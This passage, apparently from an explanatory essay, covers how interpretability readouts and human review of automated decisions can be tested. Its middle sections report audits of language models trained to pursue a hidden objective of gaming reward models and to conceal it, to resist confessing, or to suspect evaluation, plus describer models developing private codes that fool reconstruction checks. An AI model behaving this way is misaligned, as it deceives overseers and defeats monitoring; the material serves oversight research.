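where d is the distance between i and j, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood around i. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. The program then moves dots around the page until their weights, calculated with a different curve, match the original ones as closely as it can manage.

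Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves these weights unchanged. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same group and 9 between points in different groups, so the groups are clearly separate. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances themselves 10.05 and 10.44, which differ by only 4 per cent. But with σ = 1, a point in the same group still has e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of one in the other group, because the factor exp(−100/2) cancels out. The program can therefore draw the same two separate clusters for data with almost no groups in them.

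Bergam and colleagues tested this with data on 2,638 cells. They altered a copy of the data to make its groups much less distinct, and the copy's t-SNE map looked almost identical to the original's. The copy kept the order of each cell's neighbours, so a map can correctly show which cells are near each other and still mislead people about how separate the groups are. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE separates groups that are far enough apart, but people can't safely infer distinct groups in the data from islands on the map.

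Unusual cases are a bigger problem for reviewers. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often landed inside an ordinary group. A reviewer who looks for unusual cases on a t-SNE map could therefore miss the most extreme ones.

UMAP needs similar caution. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that distances between cell types on a UMAP are meaningless and that each run can give a slightly different picture. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), a project to sequence the genomes of a million Americans was criticised for a UMAP coloured by self-reported race, because the method had produced the seemingly well-defined clusters. Running UMAP several times exposes some of these artefacts, but on other data the maps look alike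 even though they show noise, so the paper also tries changing the data slightly before each run.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) examined work in biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that researchers often use these maps not only to look for ideas but also to confirm hypotheses, in ways that may lead to spurious conclusions. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises readers to test experimentally anything they think they see in a UMAP.

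### Spotting the intruder

One way to test whether a readout means anything to people is to hide a wrong item in it and ask them to find it. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) did this in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, programs that find groups of related words in a collection of texts. According to Mayhew's 2013 slides of the same title, the researchers picked a topic at random, took its five most probable words and added a word that was improbable in this topic but probable in another. They then shuffled the six words and asked online workers to find the added one.

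If "invoice" is added to a topic whose words are "goal", "league", "striker", "referee" and "penalty", most people will pick it out as the word that doesn't belong. If the topic's five words have nothing visible in common, people can only guess and will be right one time in six. Chang and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting unseen text sometimes had less meaningful topics, so a model's accuracy doesn't reliably show how well people can interpret it.

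The same test works for embeddings. A tester shows someone the five nearest neighbours of a case along with one case from elsewhere, and asks them to pick out the intruder. In 30 independent trials, a person who guesses will find five intruders on average, and ten or more only about 2 per cent of the time.

A good score shows that people see a common theme, but the model may have grouped the cases for another reason. For example, if five chest X-rays all show an enlarged heart and also come from the same scanner, people would notice the hearts even though the model might be responding to the scanner.

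AI models now do some of the work of reviewing a model's internal numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a method in which a person or a model looks at the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network and labels that part with what the inputs share. The paper warns that a label that fits well can fail when the data change.

### Predicting what the model will do

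In a harder test, people use a readout to predict how the model will respond to a new input. For a vision model, a tester can show someone pictures that strongly activate one unit of the network and pictures that hardly activate it. The person then says which of two new pictures activates the unit more. Someone who learned nothing from the examples would be right half the time.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) used extensive experiments with people to compare how interpretable the units of different models were. Larger models were no easier to interpret, and neither more training data nor newer designs and training methods helped. The models are now old, and the experiments covered only single units, although a network may spread one feature over many. More recent prediction tests mostly concern language models and use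 an AI system in place of the person.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision. An edge-finding program would outline a bird in an image without using the model, so a heat map that outlines the bird may look like a good explanation of the answer "bird" without being one.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes replacing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones and drawing the saliency map again. It explains the idea with a model that calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. One kind of map scores each input by its weight, so if the weights change from 3 and 1 to 1 and 4, the scores must change in the same way. A map that stays the same cannot show what the model learned. The researchers randomised all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, and in one layer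 at a time with the others unchanged.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed one test. It also describes a second test, which compares the attribution maps of a model trained on correct labels with those of a model trained on shuffled labels.

The failures may partly reflect the choice of images. If an image contains only a bird, maps from a trained model and a random one may both highlight the bird because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When it used images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, Guided Backpropagation passed the check.

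Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what its model sees. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because a map could change with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions. The test can rule out a bad heat map, but researchers have to measure reviewers' catch rate and false-override rate to find out whether a good one helps them catch errors.

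### Putting activations into words

By 2024, researchers were training language models to answer plain-language questions about a model's activations, but mostly for narrow tasks. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training to build a general version, which they call an activation oracle. They inserted activations into the input of a copy of the model under study and trained the copy to answer questions about them. The training used about a million examples, with tasks such as answering questions about a chatbot's instructions and guessing nearby words.

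The answers of the oracle, a tool for reading activations, were checked on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool. It was still wrong about four times in five, and because it had not been trained to express doubt, it often gave an answer when it had little evidence.

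An auditor who can list the possible answers in advance can reduce this problem by having the oracle score each one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence, and this method gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) later made oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

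Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions. Their method trains two models together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the match, the higher the reward for the first model. The researchers measure success by

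share recovered = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations).

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

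### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

If the first model writes "law" for every text about ships and "ships" for every text about law, the second model can learn the swap and rebuild the activations perfectly, even though every description is false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that models trained together consistently developed private codes of this kind in an artificial setting where the right descriptions were known.

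Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes hardly affected the reconstructions, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. The tests would not reveal the swap of law and ships, because a French translation would preserve it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites another test by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The descriptions were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet simple classifiers applied directly to the numbers were better at sorting the same activations into categories. A description can therefore be distinctive enough to identify an activation and still leave out what a reviewer needs to know.

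### Checking descriptions against known facts

A description can also be true without revealing anything about the activations, because the model that writes it has knowledge of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared the answers with those of the same model when it saw only the original text:

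| What the answers came from | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with training to read them | 64% correct | 61% correct |
| Activations, without such training | 38% | 27% |
| The text alone | 64% | 68% |

Reading the activations gave no advantage on average. The researchers then taught a model facts about made-up people and their tastes, which the describing model could not know, and both methods scored zero. When they instead taught the facts only to the describing model, the trained method gave the answer that matched those facts 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. The activations came from a model that had never learned these facts, so the answers must have come from the describing model's own knowledge or from lucky guesses.

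Newer tools do better on some tests of this kind. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, for facts such as the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 wordings tested, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions apparently brought out information that it could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so a reviewer with access to a strong model and the original text may not need the descriptions for such facts.

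Descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean history named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. They could check only statements about the text, so it is harder to know whether these patterns also hold for statements about what the model was planning or believed.

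More training does not reliably make the descriptions more accurate. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat as training continued. Bazzani and Mossing found that some of their auditing scores even fell after an early rise, although reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true statements briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

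Sometimes nobody can observe the right answer, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested. For this question, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions of the model's internal numbers changed in the expected direction. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and usually less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5 per cent of conversations, and in seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion. The comparison supports using descriptions to rank tests by realism, but it does not show how often the model was suspicious.

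### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a hidden objective that the researchers had trained into a model. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers first trained the model on made-up documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, even in harmful ways such as not recommending a visit to the doctor.

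*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams searched for the model's planted objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. The teams had different access to the model and its training data. People can therefore sometimes uncover a planted objective, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success on this task depended crucially on access to the training data.

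The researchers repeated the audit with AI agents as the auditors. Agents that could read descriptions of the activations identified the objective without the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, the researchers had changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, and the result depended on which part of the network the activations came from. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the made-up documents, a simple search worked well and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data, where they mostly looked in the later stages.

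A larger test suggests that the benefit depends on how the secret was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, and an AI agent investigated each model and then named up to ten behaviours it suspected. The agent's list included the right one 35.5 per cent of the time when it investigated by talking to the model. The best tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat on the easiest models but on average made results worse on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

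One of the best individual results came from a model biased against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. In other cases, a tool produced relevant evidence but the agent ignored or misread it, so a readout can contain the answer and still not help its reader.

Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to read. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, the input names "max" and "min" led Gemma 3 to misstate a function's range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

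The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Its predictions did not improve with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, an older tool that splits activations into labelled features. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. A planted secret word stands out because, unlike the name "max", it appears nowhere in the conversation.

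Opus made the predictions in this study, so the same descriptions might be more or less useful to people. Nobody has yet shown that human reviewers catch more of a model's errors when they have verbal descriptions of its activations.

### Choosing between a readout, examples and a test result

Suppose a hospital wants software that uses embeddings to find earlier patients similar to a new one. The manager who decides whether to buy it needs a measured test result. Testers can take 200 past patients whose diagnoses are certain and count how many have someone with the same diagnosis among their five nearest matches. The manager would learn less about accuracy from a map of the embeddings, and neat clusters on it could make poor software look good. A measured result is the best choice whenever testers know the right answers and the decision covers many cases.

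A doctor reviewing a model's embedding of one patient needs to see the patients whose embeddings are closest. The doctor can read the records of the five closest matches and apply knowledge the model lacks, and may notice that one match is useless because that patient was pregnant. The software should choose the matches by distance in the full embedding, because patients who appear close together on a two-dimensional map may be far apart in the embedding itself. An intruder test, in which doctors try to pick out an unrelated patient added to the matches, would show whether they can see what the matches have in common.

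A map or a verbal description is most useful to an engineer who doesn't yet know what is wrong. If the software keeps returning odd matches, the engineer might suspect from the map or description that it groups patients by the scanner that took their images. The engineer can then test this by comparing patients who have the same disease but were imaged on different scanners. The investigations by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues cost only about one or two dollars each, so anyone who can change the input and run the model again has little reason to rely on the description alone.

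When no such test is possible, a suspicious description is a reason to investigate, just as suspicious reasoning in an agent's log would be, but a harmless-looking description is weak grounds for approval. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. The computation required also limits what a reviewer sees. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every step of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. In one of their tests, descriptions of 50 random positions missed suspicions that the model had stated elsewhere in its answer.

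## Checking whether a review step in use is real

The records of a review step usually show who approved what and when, but rarely whether the approved judgments were right. To find that out, an auditor defines what counts as an error, then measures how often the system makes errors, how often reviewers catch them, and how often reviewers override correct judgments. The auditor also compares outcomes with and without review.

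### Why approval rates prove little

Suppose a system is wrong in 3 per cent of cases and a reviewer approves 97 per cent of its judgments. The reviewer may be perfect, or may reject three cases in every hundred without reading any of them. Over 1,000 cases, the two would produce these results:

| | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments approved | 970 | 970 |
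| Wrong judgments overridden | 30 | 1 |
| Correct judgments overridden | 0 | 29 |
| Errors after review | 0 | 58 |

An approval rate is more useful once the auditor knows the error base rate, because reviewers cannot catch more errors than they override:

catch rate ≤ share of judgments overridden / error base rate.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, which the EDPS thinks raises doubts about whether they were using their own judgment. By overriding 5 per cent of the recommendations, officers could have caught every error if the system were wrong in 5 per cent of cases, but at most a quarter of the errors if it were wrong in 20 per cent.

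Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing it. This is fair only if the record is long. In the earlier calculation, the reviewer who used the best criterion for a system that was wrong 2 per cent of the time would override only about four judgments in 1,000, and so would have a 45 per cent chance of overriding none in 200.

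### What time, reasons and agreement can show

Very short review times can show that a review is only a formality, since a reviewer who approves a 40-page file in five seconds has not read it. Long review times prove little, because people in the experiment with silent coding defects often spent their time on checks that could not have exposed the defect. The time needed also depends on the question. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a picture shows someone driving than to decide whether the driver committed an offence.

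Written reasons are good evidence of real review when they contain something the reviewer could only have learned by checking. Anyone can write "income verified" without opening the file, but "the March payslip shows 1,140, not 1,410" is hard to invent. If an organisation demands reasons only for overrides, approving becomes easier than overriding, so it should also ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

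High agreement between reviewers may only mean that they all approve nearly everything. Two people who each approve 97 per cent of cases at random will agree on about 94 per cent of them (0.97² + 0.03²). Disagreement is more informative because it reveals a minimum error rate. If two reviewers give different answers in 10 per cent of yes-or-no cases, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5 per cent.

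### Deciding the cases again

Before looking at any cases, the auditor should write down what counts as an error and what evidence settles the question. For a benefit payment, an error might be any amount other than what the rules give when applied to the full set of documents. Some questions have no answer fixed by rules. If the experts who set the standard disagree on 5 per cent of cases, they cannot reliably measure an error rate of 3 per cent.

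Next, people who know neither the system's output nor the reviewer's decision judge a sample of past cases afresh. Suppose reviewers handled 10,000 yes-or-no judgments, approving 9,700 and overriding 300:

| Reviewer's decision | Cases rechecked | Result | Estimate for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 10 judgments were wrong | 194 errors missed |
| Overridden | 100 | 70 overrides were right | 210 errors caught, 90 correct judgments spoiled |

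The system therefore made about 404 errors, an error base rate of 4 per cent. The catch rate is 210/404, or 52 per cent, and the false-override rate is 90/9,596, or 0.9 per cent. Reviewers missed 194 errors and introduced 90, leaving 284, so review lowered the error rate from 4.0 to 2.8 per cent.

The catch rate is uncertain because it depends on only ten missed errors. Even if the estimates for overrides were exact, the catch rate could plausibly be between 37 and 67 per cent. The conclusion that review reduces errors is much safer, since it requires only that more than half of the overrides are right. With 70 right out of 100, the 95 per cent interval is 60 to 78 per cent.

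Rechecking can be unfair to a reviewer who knew something that wasn't in the file. If a caseworker overrode the AI's judgment after a phone call that nobody recorded, someone who sees only the file may count a correct override as a mistake. Reviewers should therefore note such facts when they decide.

### Seeded errors at airports

Rechecking 500 approvals to find ten errors is a lot of work. A quicker way to measure the catch rate is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases. Anthropic did this when it replaced the text of permission prompts with dangerous commands. Seeding is a more direct test of whether reviewers catch errors than the comprehension audits proposed for AI-written code.

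Airports have long used this method because real bombs and guns are too rare in passengers' bags to show how well a screener detects them. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added one. If so, the screener looks at the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

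*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers 1.2 million projected threat images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. The software added threat images to the X-rays of 2.9 per cent of bags.

The researchers first asked how many projected threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

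kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Doubling the number would raise reliability to about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training. By the last six months, reaching 0.7 took 189 threats. Most screeners were by then scoring so well that their scores hardly differed, perhaps because they had improved or had seen the same images before.

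The researchers then compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of tests. A screener whose score for spotting projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent. Seeded errors were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstated how much screeners would catch, because screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items.

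One likely reason is that some projected threats are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, and 34 per cent looked wrong in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65 per cent of images of loose items in trays but only 8 per cent of images of bags. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of weapons.

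### Planting errors in other kinds of review

An invented error in a benefits file can be just as easy to recognise, for example if the applicant's number has the wrong format. The best seeds are mistakes that the system really made and someone discovered later, with names and dates changed so that reviewers do not remember them. The auditor can check whether the seeds are realistic with a ratio that Ghanem proposes for measuring whether a system and its checker tend to fail on the same cases:

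share of the system's own errors missed / share of independently seeded errors missed.

Suppose the reviewers in the example above catch 24 of 40 seeded errors and miss the other 40 per cent. Rechecking suggested that they miss 48 per cent of the system's own errors, so the ratio of the two miss rates is 1.2. A ratio well above 1 would mean that the seeded errors are too easy to spot or that reviewers tend to miss the same things as the system. Here the difference between 40 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance.

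The auditor also needs to add cases in which the system's judgment is known to be correct. The airport's software recorded only the total number of bags without a projected threat that screeners rejected, and many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that had not been taken out. Buser and colleagues therefore could not calculate a false-alarm rate or d′. The study that slipped mammograms into radiologists' normal work avoided this problem by including mammograms from healthy women.

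Seeding can change the behaviour it measures. If a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and an auditor adds 30 seeded ones, reviewers see errors almost four times as often and may become more likely to object. Airports want this effect and run the projections continuously. An auditor who wants to know how reviewers normally perform should use few seeds and spread them over several weeks. Reviewers should know that the organisation uses seeded errors, but not which cases contain them. Someone must remove each seeded error before it affects a real person.

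### How certain 24 out of 40 is

Catching 24 of 40 seeded errors is a catch rate of 60 per cent, but another 40 errors might have given a different result. A standard formula for the 95 per cent interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²),

where k is the number caught, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96. Here it gives (25.9 ± 6.4)/43.8, or about 45 to 74 per cent.

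This range can be too wide to base a decision on. Suppose the system is wrong 8 per cent of the time and reviewers override 5 per cent of its correct judgments. By the earlier formula for the error rate after review, review reduces errors only if the catch rate is above 0.92 × 0.05/0.08, or 57.5 per cent. Forty seeds are too few to tell whether it is. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 370 seeds.

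The false-override rate needs even more care, because most judgments are correct and a small change in this rate affects many of them. If reviewers wrongly override 5 of 100 correct cases in an audit, the true rate could be from 2 to 11 per cent. With a catch rate of 60 per cent, review would clearly help at 2 per cent and clearly do harm at 11 per cent. An audit should therefore usually include more correct cases than wrong ones.

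The formula also assumes that the results are independent. If only four people judged the 40 seeds, one careless reviewer could change the result a great deal, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Letting some judgments through without review

The most direct test is to let a random share of the system's judgments take effect without review and compare their error rate with the final error rate of reviewed cases. This also captures effects that the other methods miss, such as harm from the delay that review causes. If review lowers the error rate from 4.0 to 2.8 per cent, the test would need about 3,600 cases in each group for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result.

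Skipping review is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as in sorting incoming mail. It would be wrong for cancer diagnoses or benefit cuts. In those cases, the auditor can record the system's judgment, let the reviewer decide as usual, and later check both against the right answer. This works only if the auditor can still learn the right answer after the decision. Detaining a defendant, for example, prevents the auditor from learning what the defendant would have done if released.

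### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come in a form that enables the people overseeing them to understand their limits, interpret their output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). It does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

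These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The 2027 date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires only that people can be aware of automation bias, not that they are free of it. The company that provides the system must enable this awareness, although the bias also depends on conditions at the organisation that uses it. Proving that bias affected a decision is also difficult when nobody can establish the right decision.

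*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways inspectors could test compliance, with a checklist or with experiments. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and that staff have had training, but a review step that is only a formality could pass it. Experiments show whether people detect and override errors, but they take expertise and money, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. The paper suggests using experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. Many organisations could spare the time for the rechecking example above, since its 600 cases would take 100 hours at ten minutes each.

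Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, describes the worry that an organisation could escape this rule by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. Official guidance therefore says oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

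In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. How closely people follow a system can therefore matter in law, even though it does not show whether they catch the system's errors. A lender that follows a highly accurate score in 97 per cent of cases may have good reason to do so and still come under Article 22 of the GDPR.

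Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new rules generally allow automated decisions with safeguards, whereas the old ones prohibited them with narrow exceptions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Under draft guidance from the British data protection regulator (ICO, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026), the reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must consider the relevant facts before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

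| Rule | What it requires of the reviewer | What the audit adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | Whether reviewers catch its errors |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A real part in the decision, if it is not to count as solely automated | Whether that part makes decisions better |
| UK rules | Active involvement in each decision, with authority to change it | The catch rate and false-override rate |

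The EDPS's 2025 paper comes closest to describing this kind of audit. It recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers rely on the system, how the screen presents the output, and whether staff have enough time and training. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, though it says it offers no legal interpretation.

A review step can meet the legal requirements and still fail the audit, if trained reviewers with full authority catch few errors. A step can also pass the audit without meeting those requirements for every decision. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, reviewing the 100 riskiest left fewer errors than reviewing them all. Under the British draft guidance, the other 900 would count as solely automated, and the organisation would need the legal safeguards for any that had significant effects. The same would apply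 to decisions randomly left unreviewed for an audit.

Many organisations may not meet even the legal standard. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO studied more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how staff can approve automated judgments in bulk. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could seem to have hidden earnings.

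Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, investigations found that many staff processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy. The staff had the power and knowledge to override the system, so a checklist might have found nothing wrong. Planting a test case with payslips showing that the person had earned nothing while on benefits would have been a better test.

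Reviewers can also have formal power to override a system without being free to use it. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help unemployed people received, and advisers could change its classification. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. An auditor should therefore ask reviewers privately what happens when they object, and count how many of their overrides a manager later reverses.

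### Legitimising bad systems and absorbing the blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys the evidence and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies can make matters worse, because a government agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to its reviewers, without having to justify using the algorithm. He would instead require agencies to show in advance that the system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

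Some evidence supports Green's argument. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Those who received recommendations were no more likely to follow a fair system than a discriminatory one, and employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness. In the British mammography study, however, reviewers were right about 96 per cent of the time when they overrode the AI's flags. Green's argument is strongest where nobody has measured what reviewers catch, or where the system's basic rule is wrong, as it was with Robodebt.

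Madeleine Elish's objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is that a human operator, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame for a failure, which "protects the integrity of the technological system". She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show. The driver was plainly at fault, but according to the EDPS, American investigators also found that Uber had not done enough to ensure that its drivers paid attention.

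An audit can help divide blame fairly. If nine out of ten trained reviewers miss the same seeded error, the cause is probably the display, the workload or the task, and punishing a reviewer who missed a similar error in a real case will not prevent the next miss. The organisation has more reason to look at the individual when nine out of ten reviewers catch the error.

Supporters of oversight reply that it also provides accountability. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that someone must answer for harmful decisions, and an AI system cannot be held liable because it has no legal personality. They also argue that a person can respond to individual circumstances. For example, a teacher might extend a deadline after learning that a failing student is caring for siblings.

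These are good reasons to have a responsible person, but not necessarily to have someone approve every case. Ghanem assigns accountability to a named owner who sets the system's rules, not to the operator who approves single actions. That would also reduce the risk Elish describes. Likewise, people affected by a decision can contest it through an appeal, where they give the human reviewer new evidence. Appeals do not help people who never learn of the error or cannot face the process, so an appeal can replace review only where such people are few or the harm is small.

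Laux accepts that reviewers are fallible and proposes designing institutions with that in mind. His principles include justifying an organisation's use of a system, rotating the people who oversee it, having several people share decisions and letting courts hear complaints. In its account of these principles, the EDPS adds that organisations should disclose how well their oversight performed in tests. This would partly answer Green, because an agency could hardly use its reviewers to defend a flawed system if it had to publish that they caught 10 per cent of errors.
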